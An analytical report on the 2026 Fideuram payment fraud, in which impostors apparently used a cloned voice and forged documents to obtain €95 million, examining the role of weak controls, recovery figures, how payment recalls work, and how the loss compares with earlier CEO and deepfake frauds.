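The argument that weak controls allowed the fraud rests on the small part the cloned voice played. According to Williams, the head of finance fell for a text message followed by a real order, and the message to him was the decisive confirmation. Fideuram made eleven payments over three days, and there is no report that anyone called Messina during that time. A call to him would have ended the fraud, however convincing the clone was.

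Fraudsters also used this script before convincing voice clones were easy to get. Williams found that the suspect in the Fideuram case has the same name as a man whom an American court sentenced to 43 months in prison in 2018. That man had taken part in a ring that posed as executives and persuaded employees to wire money for confidential deals, including secret takeovers. The shared name does not prove that they are the same man, and even if they are, the earlier conviction would not show what he did at Fideuram. The earlier fraud shows the script's age either way, but the ring took a little over $1 million, so someone who thinks AI was decisive could answer that the old method worked on a much smaller scale.

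The disagreement comes partly from the word "decisive". The fraud may have needed both a convincing lawyer and a finance department that didn't call back, in which case removing either would have prevented it. The question is then whether Molesini would have gone ahead with only the message and the forged documents. Only he can say, and he has not spoken publicly in any of these accounts. No one has yet published proof that the voice was a clone.

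The controls seem to explain more of the loss than the cloned voice does. The voice may explain why Molesini believed the request, but not why his belief was enough to send €95 million to beneficiaries that, as far as anyone has reported, no one had checked. Companies can also improve their controls, but they cannot get rid of voice cloning. This judgment would change if someone at Fideuram had made a proper call-back and fraudsters had intercepted it.

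### Code words and shared questions

A code word is a word or phrase that two people agree on in advance, so that either can ask for it if a call seems doubtful. In 2025 the FBI advised families to choose one, which costs nothing. It works however good the clone is, because copying someone's voice from recordings doesn't reveal a secret he has never said in public.

Companies find code words harder to manage than families do. If every pair among 20 senior people has its own word, they need 190 words. If they all share one, any of the 20 can leak it. Anyone who breaks into a mailbox can find a word sent by email, and a word used on a call with an impostor has to be replaced. An impostor can also ask for the word, saying he needs to be sure he is talking to the right person. A sensible rule is that only the person who received the call may ask for the word.

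A bigger problem is probably that people forget a code word they rarely use. Messina and Molesini might have agreed on one at a security briefing, forgotten it by the following year and been too embarrassed to admit it. A subordinate who hears the wrong word from his chief executive has to decide whether the caller is a criminal or the real chief executive, who has forgotten it.

A question about something both people know, like the one about Vigna's book, doesn't have to be arranged in advance. It works best when the answer is recent and was shared in person, because an impostor may have read old emails or taken over the account that holds the chat history. Questions about a spouse's name or a home town work poorly for a public figure. An employee can also ask about something that never happened, such as a dinner the previous Tuesday, and see whether the caller plays along. This is harder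 for an impostor to prepare for, but a genuine caller who is distracted might play along too.

Codes and questions establish who is speaking, but if Molesini's head of finance had used either one, Molesini would have answered correctly. A company therefore also needs to check the original order and the reason for it.

### Approvals inside a company system

The most thorough remedy is to refuse all payment orders made by message, phone or email. The person who wants the payment has to enter or approve it in the company's system, using their own login and a physical device such as a smart card. The device holds a secret key and uses it to calculate a digital signature from the payment details. If someone later changes the amount or the account number, the signature no longer matches and the system rejects the payment.

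The forged power of attorney at Fideuram apparently looked right, and a reader could judge it only by its appearance. To add a digital signature, rather than an image of a signature, the fraudsters would have needed the signatory's key.

It matters whose approval the system requires. If Fideuram had asked only for Molesini's signature, he would have signed with his own card in good faith. The system would have helped only if a transfer on Intesa's behalf required Intesa's approval, given with Messina's key or that of someone he had authorised. Subsidiaries often have separate systems from their parents, so this takes money and time to build. It also delays transfers in the rare genuine emergency, and if emergencies are exempt, fraudsters can claim one, as the false Messina did.

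Criminals can also misuse official channels. Forbes Italia describes a fraud against the online bank Revolut in which criminals reportedly took over a certified email account at Italy's interior ministry, used it to send a false investigative request, and obtained files on about 700 customers. Certified email gives a message legal standing in Italy, similar to registered post, but it can't show that the account's owner sent the message. An approval system has the same weakness if a thief can log in with a stolen password, which is why the physical device is worth the inconvenience.

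Delays and limits are a cruder safeguard. A company can hold large payments to new beneficiaries for a day, or cap the total it will send them until someone outside the chain of command has reviewed the deal. Fideuram's experience suggests that the cap is more dependable. The Portuguese bank raised its concerns after money had arrived, so a hold on every payment might have delayed that warning too. A cap of €5 million could have limited Fideuram's loss to the first of the eleven payments. But a bank's treasury does move large sums quickly, so it would need exemptions for its usual counterparties.

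### Official advice

Official guidance from 2025 and 2026 mostly agrees on the call-back. The FBI's advice on new numbers and accounts amounts to one, and it would have applied to the unfamiliar number in Molesini's case. But the recipient has to remember the advice while a senior person is telling him to hurry, and a recent police warning did not protect the Singapore finance director. Guidance is more likely to help if a company turns it into a rule that applies even to the chairman, so that an employee who calls back is following procedure and doesn't have to express doubt about anyone.

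In a communication dated 8 June 2026, Italy's financial intelligence unit, the UIF (2026), describes fraudsters using instant payments, crypto-assets and virtual IBANs, which are account numbers that pass money on to another account. The unit linked more than 80,000 suspicious-transaction reports to fraud between 2021 and 2025. The people who file such reports see the transfer but not the message that prompted it, so a chief executive's name and a familiar voice don't influence them. The reports come late, though, because a bank can usually report a transfer as suspicious only after somebody has ordered it.

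## How the money was moved and how much came back

Fideuram raised the alarm on 25 February, two days after the transfers began. According to il Giornale, a bank in China blocked more than €40 million and sent it back, and prosecutors found another €13 million in a Portuguese bank. The rest passed through other foreign accounts and was converted into cryptocurrency.

### The route abroad

Reuters and il Giornale report that the payments went mainly to China and Hong Kong, while Williams describes the recipients as Portuguese companies. Both accounts could be right if the Portuguese companies forwarded the money to Asia, or if Fideuram sent some payments to Portugal and others directly to Asia.

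The way the money came back is weak evidence that it was sent directly to Asia. A bank's request to return a transfer normally follows the path the payment took. If the money had reached China from a Portuguese account, the Chinese bank would mostly have dealt with the bank in Portugal. But Il Giornale reports that Fideuram contacted other banks and one in China returned the money, though the newspaper may have left out a step.

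Corriere's follow-up story of 26 September describes one route in more detail. It says the money passed through accounts in Malta, then Luxembourg and the Netherlands, before going to a Canadian money-transfer platform and finally to two Bitcoin wallets that investigators link to the 48-year-old suspect. The aggregator Zazoom Social News reproduces the story's opening, which includes this passage, in *Truffa Fideuram indagato un 48enne israeliano* (2026). Corriere puts the details about the platform and the wallets in quotation marks, so they probably come from a court document.

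Corriere links only €4 million to the suspect and doesn't say how much money took this route in total. The other missing millions may have gone through different countries.

A chain like this gives the fraudsters time. The money can pass through the whole chain in a day or two. Each account is at a different bank, which has to be told about the fraud before it can act, and each country adds another authority. Italian prosecutors can get help from Malta, Luxembourg and the Netherlands fairly directly under EU rules, but they have to send Canada a formal request, which can take months.

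### How much came back

Reports differ on how much Fideuram recovered. Reuters' sources said it got back roughly €53 million and €36 million was missing, which leaves about €6 million of the €95 million unexplained. A day later, il Giornale reported €59 million recovered and €36 million missing. La Stampa put the loss at €39.5 million.

The newspaper La Verità found another figure, €38 million, in Fideuram's accounts for the first half of 2026. The opening of its article, carried in Zazoom Social News' *Truffato l’ex presidente di Fideuram Spillati 95 milioni con IA e Whatsapp* (2026), says the amount was listed under "charges not related to ordinary operations", an item that was zero a year earlier.

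| Source | Recovered or frozen | Missing | Share of €95 million recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | €53 million | €36 million | 56% |
| La Stampa | €55.5 million (by subtraction) | €39.5 million | 58% |
| La Verità, in Zazoom Social News | €57 million (by subtraction) | €38 million (if the charge is the loss) | 60% |
| il Giornale | €59 million | €36 million | 62% |

Il Giornale's €59 million appears to be €95 million minus €36 million. The same article lists only two recoveries, the €13 million in Portugal and "more than" €40 million in China, which add up to a little over €53 million. There may have been smaller recoveries too, since Corriere writes that the bank and investigators had recovered "mainly" those two sums.

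The payment dates and amounts Williams gives suggest how the other figures might fit together. If the Chinese bank returned exactly the four payments made on 25 February, it returned about €42.4 million, which would match "more than €40 million". Adding the €13 million in Portugal gives €55.4 million. Williams's eleven payments total about €94.8 million, so €39.4 million would be missing, almost exactly La Stampa's figure.

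The €36 million could then be the money investigators have lost track of, excluding the roughly €4 million they traced to the suspect's wallets but have not recovered. This would also explain the gap in Reuters' figures. About €2.4 million of that gap would come from rounding the Chinese sum down to €40 million, and the rest would be the money in the wallets.

This is only a guess that fits the numbers. Nobody has reported that the Chinese bank returned the last day's payments in particular, and Corriere treats €36 million as the whole loss. Alternatively, €39.5 million may have been missing when the judge signed the seizure decree in May, and Fideuram may have recovered a few million more by September.

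Whale Alert's *Fideuram says impersonation scam moved €95M overseas* (2026), a short summary of a cryptocurrency news article, also reports that about €55 million was recovered and €39.5 million was lost. It adds little support for these figures, because the article may have taken them from the Italian press. Its headline attributes the account to Fideuram, which declined to comment to Reuters.

The best estimate seems to be that about €55 million, or 58%, was recovered and between €36 million and €39.5 million is missing. Il Giornale wrote on 25 September that "at least" €36 million was missing.

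All these percentages count the Portuguese money as recovered, but a preventive seizure only freezes it, and Fideuram gets it back when a court releases it. Only the money from China, between 42% and 45% of the total, has been reported as returned.

### The €38 million in the accounts

La Verità links the €38 million charge to the fraud, which is plausible because the item was empty a year earlier and the sum falls within the range of reported losses. The accounts also refer to growing operational risks from fraud. But neither phrase the newspaper quotes refers to the February payments, and the item could include other costs.

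La Verità reports only that Fideuram entered €38 million among the charges. Zazoom's summary calls the sum a provision, which is money a company sets aside for a loss it expects but can't yet measure exactly. Fideuram could reverse part of a provision if investigators find more of the money. If the bank has instead written the money off, it would record any later recovery as income.

If the whole charge relates to the fraud, Fideuram expected in June to recover about €57 million of the €95 million. It would then be counting on getting back the money seized in Portugal, because the money returned from China is well below €57 million.

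### How a payment recall works

A bank can't simply pull back an international transfer. The sending bank issues an instruction, usually over the Swift messaging network, and the banks involved adjust the balances they hold with one another. If the sending and receiving banks have no direct relationship, one or more intermediary banks pass the payment along. Once the receiving bank has credited the recipient's account, the money formally belongs to the recipient.

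A payment recall is a request to undo a transfer. The sending bank quotes the payment's reference number, gives fraud as the reason and asks the banks along the route to stop the payment or return it. An intermediary that still has the payment can stop it. Otherwise the request reaches the receiving bank, which checks whether the money is still in the account.

If it is, the receiving bank can usually block the account temporarily under its country's fraud and money-laundering rules and report its suspicions to the authorities. It can ask the customer to agree to return the money, but a fraudster will refuse or not answer. The bank may then wait for a police or court order, or ask the sending bank for an indemnity, a promise to cover the receiving bank's losses if the customer sues.

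Receiving banks are cautious about returning money because a company that regrets a purchase could also claim fraud, and they have only the sending bank's word for what happened. Fideuram was in a better position than most victims because it was a bank and part of a large group. Its staff could contact other banks directly, while an ordinary company must first persuade its own bank to do so.

A recall can't retrieve money that has already left the account. If the law allows, the receiving bank can tell the sending bank where the money went, and the sending bank then has to make a new request to the next bank. Fraudsters often split the money between several accounts when they move it on, so the sending bank has to make five or ten requests instead of one.

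This is why it matters to act within hours of a transfer. If the guess about the Chinese money is right, Fideuram recovered all of the roughly €42 million it sent on the day of the alarm. Of the about €52 million it sent on the two days before, only a quarter, the €13 million in Portugal, could still be recovered.

The time difference may also have helped. China is seven hours ahead of Italy in winter, so a transfer that leaves Milan in the afternoon arrives after Chinese offices have closed. The recipient may not be able to use the money until the next morning, which gives the sending bank a night to warn the receiving bank. The published accounts don't give the hour of any payment.

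The €13 million seized in Portugal was presumably blocked early too. The judge signed the seizure decree in May, about three months after the fraud, and fraudsters with free access to the account would have emptied it long before then. Williams reports that the Portuguese bank, Banco BPI, was suspicious by 25 February, which is consistent with this.

### Freezes through the FBI and Interpol

Police forces have their own ways of contacting a foreign bank quickly. In the United States, a victim reports the fraud to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, giving the account details and the time of the transfer. If the receiving bank is American, the center's Recovery Asset Team asks it to hold the money.

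If the money has gone abroad, the FBI works through its offices in US embassies and through FinCEN, the Treasury's financial intelligence unit. FinCEN asks its counterpart in the receiving country to have the money stopped. The FBI calls this procedure the Financial Fraud Kill Chain.

Interpol runs a similar system called I-GRIP, short for Global Rapid Intervention of Payments. Police in the victim's country send the payment details over Interpol's secure network to police in the receiving country, who contact the bank. This avoids the formal request between governments that prosecutors would otherwise need before anyone acted. Interpol can't give banks orders, so the result depends on local law and on whether somebody in the receiving country acts on the request in time.

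In both systems, the first aim is to hold the money temporarily. Returning it takes longer and may require a court order, especially if several victims paid into the same account.

The FBI's published success rate for its procedure is the share of the money at stake that was frozen in the cases the team took up. It leaves out the losses of the many victims who notice too late for the team to try. Frozen money also counts as a success before the victim has received any of it. The rate is therefore not a reliable measure of a company's own chance of recovering its money.

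Reuters and il Giornale credit Fideuram's recoveries to cooperation between banks and between the Chinese, Portuguese and Italian authorities. Neither mentions the FBI or Interpol. The FBI could in principle help an Italian victim if the payments were in dollars, since dollar payments usually pass through a bank in the United States. The reports give the sums only in euros or converted from euros, so they don't establish which currency was sent.

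### Why cryptocurrency is harder to recover

Reuters' sources said that the remaining money could not be traced after its conversion into cryptocurrency. Il Giornale specifies Bitcoin.

A bank can block an account, but a Bitcoin wallet may have no company behind it that could do the same. The owner of such a wallet holds a private key, a long secret number, and the network accepts any payment signed with it. A judge in Milan can order the coins seized, but nobody can carry out the order without the key. No one can reverse a confirmed Bitcoin payment either, although the recipient can send the coins back.

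Investigators can follow bitcoin from wallet to wallet without asking a foreign bank for its records, because the blockchain, a public ledger, records every payment. But the ledger shows wallet addresses, not names, and criminals can break up the trail by mixing their coins with other people's or exchanging them for another cryptocurrency.

Cryptocurrency users are easiest to identify when money enters or leaves the system. Someone had to sell the coins for euros or another ordinary currency, and a regulated business should have checked the buyer's identity. That may be how investigators connected the two wallets with the suspect, though he may have used a false identity.

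The fraudsters will also need an exchange or a private buyer to turn the coins into ordinary money. An exchange that recognises the coins can freeze them. Il Giornale writes that investigators hope to reach the cryptocurrency before the fraudsters cash it in. The investigators may have years, since the coins can sit untouched, but the coins' value in euros will change in the meantime.

### The EU's payee-name check

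For the EU's payee-name check, the payer's bank sends the recipient's name and account number to the recipient's bank, which compares them with its records and replies within seconds. EU law cannot require a reply from banks it doesn't cover, such as those in Shanghai or Hong Kong, and they may not be allowed to answer an Italian bank's question about a customer's name. The rule therefore applies to euro transfers within the EU, not to payments to China or Hong Kong. Banks can make similar checks abroad through voluntary services, but only if the receiving bank takes part.

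It is less clear whether the check applied to the payments to Portugal. Both banks were in the EU, but the rule exempts transfers through the large-value systems that banks commonly use for payments of several million euros, and none of the reports names the system Fideuram used.

It probably wouldn't have helped anyway, because the fraudsters supplied both the names and the account numbers and could have given the real account holders' names. A match might even have reassured Fideuram's staff.

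### Recovery in other cases

Massimo Moratti recovered much more of his money than Fideuram did. Prosecutors returned almost all of the nearly €1 million he lost, according to il Giornale. Police had found it in Dutch bank accounts, ANSA reported, so it was still in the EU banking system, where Italian prosecutors could get it frozen fairly easily.

The finance director in Singapore was also lucky that the fraudsters' second request made him suspicious only a day after he had paid. The Singapore and Hong Kong police secured the $499,000, which shows that money sent to Hong Kong, one of the main reported destinations for Fideuram's money, can still be secured.

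Arup's employee took a week or more to discover the fraud, so whoever controlled the Hong Kong accounts had days to move the money on before anyone could ask a bank to hold it.

The other two Milan banks recovered part of their money, but il Giornale doesn't say how much. Investigators traced the part found in Barcelona even though it had already passed through several countries.

Greed exposed the fraud in Singapore, and it may have cost the Fideuram gang money too. The gang asked for larger payments each day, so the largest were the most recent when the alarm was raised. If the gang had stopped on the evening of 24 February, they would have asked for about €42 million less, but they might have kept as much or more, because nobody at Fideuram is known to have been suspicious by then.

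## Whether this was the largest such loss reported

Fideuram's loss appears to be the largest reported for a single organisation in a fraud that used AI to imitate a real person. It is the largest both by the amount transferred, about €95 million, and by the amount still missing, at least €36 million. But nobody has published proof that AI produced the lawyer's voice, and older frauds without AI have cost single victims more.

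The comparison covers single schemes against one organisation in which someone authorised a payment because AI imitated a real person. It excludes thefts by hackers who move the money themselves, the combined takings of gangs with many victims, and frauds on private individuals such as Massimo Moratti.

A search of recent news for a larger case found one candidate, the American prosecution over $129 million, which involves many victims. The search did not cover incident databases such as the AI Incident Database, so it would have missed a case recorded only there, and it could have missed one that only a local newspaper covered.

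### The ranking

| Date | Victim | Channel | Transferred | Missing | Evidence for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Fideuram, Italy | WhatsApp, phone call, emails | €95 million ($108 million) | €36–39.5 million ($41–45 million) | Fair: unnamed sources, no published analysis |
| 2020 | Unnamed, Hong Kong | Phone call, emails | About $35 million at most | Not reported | Weak: investigators' belief, in a court filing |
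| May 2026 | Banca Ifis, Italy | WhatsApp, emails, phone call | About €24 million ($27 million) | Part recovered, amount not reported | Fair: press accounts of an open investigation |
| January 2024 | Arup, Hong Kong | Message, video meeting | HK$200 million ($25.6 million) | Not reported | Good: police and the company, on record |
| By September 2026 | Small bank, Italy | WhatsApp, emails, phone call | About €2 million ($2.3 million) | Part recovered, amount not reported | Fair: press accounts of an open investigation |
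| March 2025 | Multinational, Singapore | WhatsApp, phone call, video meeting | $499,000 | None | Good: police, on record |
| 2019 | Energy firm, UK | Phone call | €220,000 ($243,000) | Not reported | Weak: the victim's insurer |

The dollar figures for the three Italian banks use the exchange rate in Reuters' September 2026 story, about $1.14 to the euro, rather than the rates on the days of the transfers. Fideuram would still rank first in money transferred at a different rate, because it sent about three times as much as the next victim. Ifis, however, would fall below Arup at any rate under about $1.07, and their order is also uncertain because the €24 million that il Giornale reports for Ifis is approximate.

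The Fideuram case leads by less when only the missing money is counted. Williams, following the seizure decree, reports that Fideuram recovered all €42.565 million it had sent to an account at the Bank of China in Hong Kong, and that about €39.5 million is missing. Reuters' sources put the missing sum at €36 million, or about $41 million.

Fideuram's unrecovered loss of $41 million ranks first even if Arup and the Hong Kong victim of 2020 recovered nothing, and neither is known to have recovered anything. The Hong Kong loss was at most $35 million, so the two cases would be roughly level if investigators found about €5 million more of Fideuram's money. According to one account, the Hong Kong victim sent only $400,000, which would put that case well down the table.

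The biggest doubt about Fideuram's ranking is whether the fraudsters used AI at all. Reuters' sources said the callers replicated the voice with AI, but Intesa and Fideuram have not confirmed it. Williams's step-by-step summary of the decree describes the false Nastasi only as an impostor who used the lawyer's name and doesn't mention a cloned voice at that point, though the summary may have left it out. In the Arup case, the company's spokesperson and the Hong Kong police both said publicly that the fraudsters used fakes.

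Arup would therefore rank first if the comparison included only cases in which the victim or the police confirmed on the record that AI was used. If investigators also had to have examined footage or a recording, the best candidate would probably be the 4.9 million Singapore dollars paid after a fake meeting with the prime minister, since police obtained footage of that meeting and listed its flaws.

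### The $129 million ring

News reports on the American prosecution, such as ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), give a total larger than Fideuram's loss. That total covers everything the gang allegedly took between 2024 and 2026. A gang's total depends heavily on how long it operates before the police catch it, so it is a poor measure of how much one deceived company can lose.

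Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) lists the six victims that the prosecutors' press release describes:

- a financial technology company in the United Kingdom, $11.6 million
- a pet food company in Florida, $5.2 million
- a hospital system in Missouri, $4.8 million
- a mutual fund company in Massachusetts, $4.6 million
- a hospital system in California, $3.0 million
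- a bank in Rhode Island, $2.7 million

These losses add up to about $31.9 million. The release does not itemise the other victims' losses, which total about $97 million. Even if a single company had lost all of that, the amount would be less than the $108 million Fideuram sent.

The same arithmetic doesn't rule out an unrecovered loss larger than Fideuram's, because one of those other victims could have lost more than $41 million and recovered none of it. This seems unlikely, since the largest itemised loss is less than a third of that amount, and prosecutors have little reason to leave their most striking example out of a press release. The release doesn't say how much any victim recovered. The three defendants are presumed innocent, and the United States is still seeking their extradition.

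In October 2024 Hong Kong police announced 27 arrests over a romance scam in which the fraudsters allegedly used deepfakes on video calls. The scam took about $46 million, more than Arup lost, but from many victims across several countries.

### Thefts by intrusion

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, nearly 60 times what Fideuram sent. The Record reported in November that the FBI had blamed North Korea. Futurism reported that, according to Binance's investigation, the thieves prepared for months, held fake job interviews and hijacked an AI tool.

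So the Binance thieves used both deception and AI, but the two thefts differed in how the money left. Fideuram's staff sent the money themselves, so a phone call to Messina would have stopped them. Someone who breaks into a system and moves the money doesn't need anyone to believe a payment order, so there is nobody to make such a call.

Some thefts are harder to classify. In August 2024 callers posing as support staff for Google and the cryptocurrency exchange Gemini talked a man in Washington into giving them access to his accounts. They took more than 4,100 bitcoin, then worth over $230 million, according to US prosecutors and the online investigator ZachXBT. The callers deceived him by phone, as the false Nastasi deceived Molesini, but then moved the coins themselves. They posed as employees he had never met, so they didn't need to imitate anyone's voice.

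### Larger frauds without AI

The Fideuram loss is no longer the largest once frauds without AI are included. The clearest example is Banco Noroeste, a Brazilian bank that lost $242 million in the 1990s, about $191 million of it in cash and the rest in interest. A Nigerian fraudster, Emmanuel Nwude, posed as the governor of Nigeria's central bank and persuaded a senior Noroeste executive to finance a new airport in Abuja that did not exist. Both the executive and Molesini thought they were dealing with a powerful man in finance, but only the executive had been promised a large personal commission, which gave him a reason to keep the deal from his colleagues. He also made the payments over years, and the loss was discovered when the Spanish bank Santander was preparing to buy Noroeste.

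Google and Facebook together lost over $120 million between 2013 and 2015. Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian, registered a company in Latvia with the same name as Quanta Computer, a Taiwanese manufacturer that supplied both firms. He and his accomplices then emailed the firms invoices backed by forged contracts and letters. Google paid about $23 million and Facebook about $99 million. Rimasauskas pleaded guilty, and a New York court sentenced him in 2019 to five years in prison.

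Facebook's payments were slightly smaller than Fideuram's in nominal dollars, but American consumer prices have risen by more than a third since 2015, so they were larger in today's money. Facebook recovered most of the money, and Google said it had recouped its own loss.

The fraud on the two firms worked differently from CEO fraud. Large companies expect bills from their suppliers, so Rimasauskas could use documents that looked routine instead of inventing a secret deal or posing as an impatient chief executive.

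Two other victims permanently lost more than Fideuram appears to have. In January 2016 Crelan, a Belgian bank, disclosed that a fraud had cost it more than €70 million, about $76 million at the time. The bank said an internal audit had uncovered the fraud but gave few details, and the press has generally described it as CEO fraud.

In the same month FACC, an Austrian maker of aircraft parts, disclosed a fraud of about €50 million. Someone posing as the chief executive had emailed an employee in the finance department and asked for money for a secret acquisition. FACC stopped about €11 million and lost about €42 million, slightly more than the higher estimate of Fideuram's missing money. Fideuram sent nearly twice as much but recovered far more of it.

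The fraud against the Italian engineering group Maire Tecnimont was smaller but more closely resembles the Fideuram case. Il Giornale puts the loss at €18 million. The Economic Times, an Indian newspaper, reported it in January 2019 as $18.6 million, or about €16 million, so Il Giornale may have mistaken dollars for euros.

According to The Economic Times, fraudsters emailed the head of the group's Indian subsidiary in the name of the group's chief executive. They then held conference calls about a confidential acquisition in China, in which several people posed as the chief executive, a lawyer based in Switzerland and other senior managers. The subsidiary sent three payments to banks in Hong Kong in November 2018.

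A fraud seven years earlier had the same main elements as the Fideuram fraud: a parent company's chief executive, a subsidiary with cash, a secret takeover and a lawyer on the phone. The Indian newspaper described people playing parts and did not mention cloned voices.

### The man in the minister's mask

Between 2015 and 2017, fraudsters posed as Jean-Yves Le Drian, who was France's defence minister for most of that time. They phoned wealthy people, company heads and foreign officials and asked for money to free French hostages in the Middle East. On some video calls, a man wearing a silicone mask of Le Drian's face sat in a mock ministerial office with a flag and a portrait of the president. The picture was poor and the calls were short, so victims had little chance to study the mask.

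Most of the people they approached paid nothing, but a few lost large sums. The Turkish businessman İnan Kıraç sent about $47 million, nearly twice what Arup sent. Press estimates of the gang's total takings range from €55 million to €80 million. A Paris court convicted Gilbert Chikli and an accomplice in 2020.

A fraudster using the same story today could replace the mask with face-swapping software. The fraudsters who deceived Moratti in 2025 did almost the same thing, using only sound. He sent them about €1 million, a small fraction of what Kıraç had sent to the gang with the rubber mask.

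### How much AI adds

These older frauds suggest that AI wasn't necessary for a loss the size of Fideuram's. Banco Noroeste lost more in the 1990s, and FACC lost about as much to an email fraud. The amount of money the deceived person can send seems to matter more than the technology.

But the older impostors mostly avoided imitating anyone their victim knew well. The fraudsters who targeted FACC wrote emails, and Rimasauskas posed as a company. Most of Le Drian's targets knew the minister only from television, so a man in a mask could pass for him over a bad connection. Molesini knew Nastasi personally, and fooling him without a voice clone would have taken an unusually good mimic.

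AI also reduces the number of people a gang needs. Several people played executives on the calls that deceived Maire Tecnimont's subsidiary, while the Arup gang filled a meeting with recordings. If each fraud needs fewer people, gangs may attempt more of them, and the effect of AI would then appear in the number of victims before the size of the largest loss.

The gang in the American indictment allegedly targeted thousands of companies, according to *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026). The six itemised victims lost an average of $5.3 million. If the others lost similar amounts, there were about 24 victims, so even with only 2,000 targets, about one in 80 paid. This estimate is very rough, because the six may not be typical, but it suggests that most companies refuse or ignore such requests even when the gang has AI, and that a gang can still take a great deal of money from the few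 that pay.

The FBI's statistics don't show a surge in the years when voice cloning became cheap. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded these totals for business email compromise:

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 21,832 | $2.7 billion |
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.9 billion |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.8 billion |

If AI had made this type of fraud much more successful by 2024, these figures would probably have risen. They may miss a change, since companies could have become better at stopping ordinary email fraud while AI helped criminals deceive new victims. They also end before the Milan cases, and the software has improved since. But a record loss reflects one gang's luck with one victim, so for the years they cover, these figures are better evidence of the amount of fraud.

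On this evidence, AI seems to have made an old fraud work on people who would otherwise have noticed that the voice was a stranger's, but it doesn't seem to have made the largest losses much larger yet. There would be good reason to revise that view if investigators established that voice clones were used in a steady run of losses above €50 million. So far there is one loss of that size, and the evidence that it involved a clone is incomplete.

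### What the figures miss

The FBI's totals work out at about $129,000 per complaint in 2024, and Fideuram sent more than 800 times that. The totals depend on victims filing complaints, and most of those who do are American. A foreign bank that goes to its own prosecutors, as Fideuram did, may not appear in them.

The FBI has also reported $55 billion in "exposed" losses worldwide between October 2013 and December 2023. That figure includes money that fraudsters tried but failed to steal, so it isn't comparable with the annual totals or the amount missing at Fideuram.

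Companies often have good reasons to keep such losses quiet. A bank whose chairman fell for a false message may worry about losing its clients' confidence, and a company that has recovered most of its money has little to gain from publicity. Stock-market rules can force a listed company to disclose a loss that is large for its size, but companies that can afford to send €95 million are often so large that losing it hardly affects their results. Intesa, for example, earns billions of euros a year. Facebook had lost $99 million by 2015, but the public learned that it was one of the victims only in 2017, when Fortune magazine identified the companies left unnamed in an American indictment.

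Even when such frauds become public, disclosure is slow. The public heard about Fideuram seven months after the transfers, and about the 2020 Hong Kong case more than a year and a half after the call. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) describes an October 2024 attempt on a New York investment firm that became public only with the indictment of November 2026. An employee there had already authorised a $2.85 million transfer when the firm's operations department stopped it. A larger fraud than Fideuram's could therefore have taken place in 2025 or 2026 and still be unreported.

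It is just as hard to tell which known losses involved AI. In August 2024 Orion, a chemicals company based in Luxembourg, told American regulators that criminals had tricked an employee into making several transfers, and that it expected a charge of about $60 million. The filing did not mention AI. If the criminals used a cloned voice, Orion would rank second in the table by money transferred, and might rank first by money still missing, depending on how much it recovered.

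Ordinary frauds can also be wrongly reported as deepfakes. A company that paid a fraudster may find it less embarrassing to blame new technology than to admit that someone believed an ordinary phone call. A victim who heard a convincing voice may sincerely assume that a computer generated it, and journalists have a reason to prefer that version because it makes a better story.

Totals from companies that sell security products should be read with particular care. Resemble AI, which sells both voice cloning and deepfake detection, put losses from deepfake fraud at more than $200 million in the first quarter of 2025, nearly eight times Arup's loss. The best-known impersonation frauds of those months took about €1 million from Moratti and $499,000 from the Singapore company. The total may include many investment scams and other frauds on the public, which have little to do with a company's payment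 checks.

The consulting firm Deloitte has forecast that generative AI could raise American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. The 2023 figure can't be a total for known AI frauds, because it is almost as large as the $12.5 billion in losses that the FBI recorded from internet crime of every kind that year. The forecast therefore doesn't show how much victims have lost to AI fraud so far.

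Surveys have a similar problem. *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns* (Palmer, 2026) cites a survey in which three quarters of cybersecurity leaders said their organisation had faced a suspected deepfake incident in the past year. A quarter of victims reportedly lost more than $1 million. A "suspected" incident could be anything from a confirmed fake to a strange phone call, and security chiefs whose organisations suffered serious harm may be more likely to respond. Even reliable answers would show only how common losses above $1 million are, not whether any exceeded €95 million.
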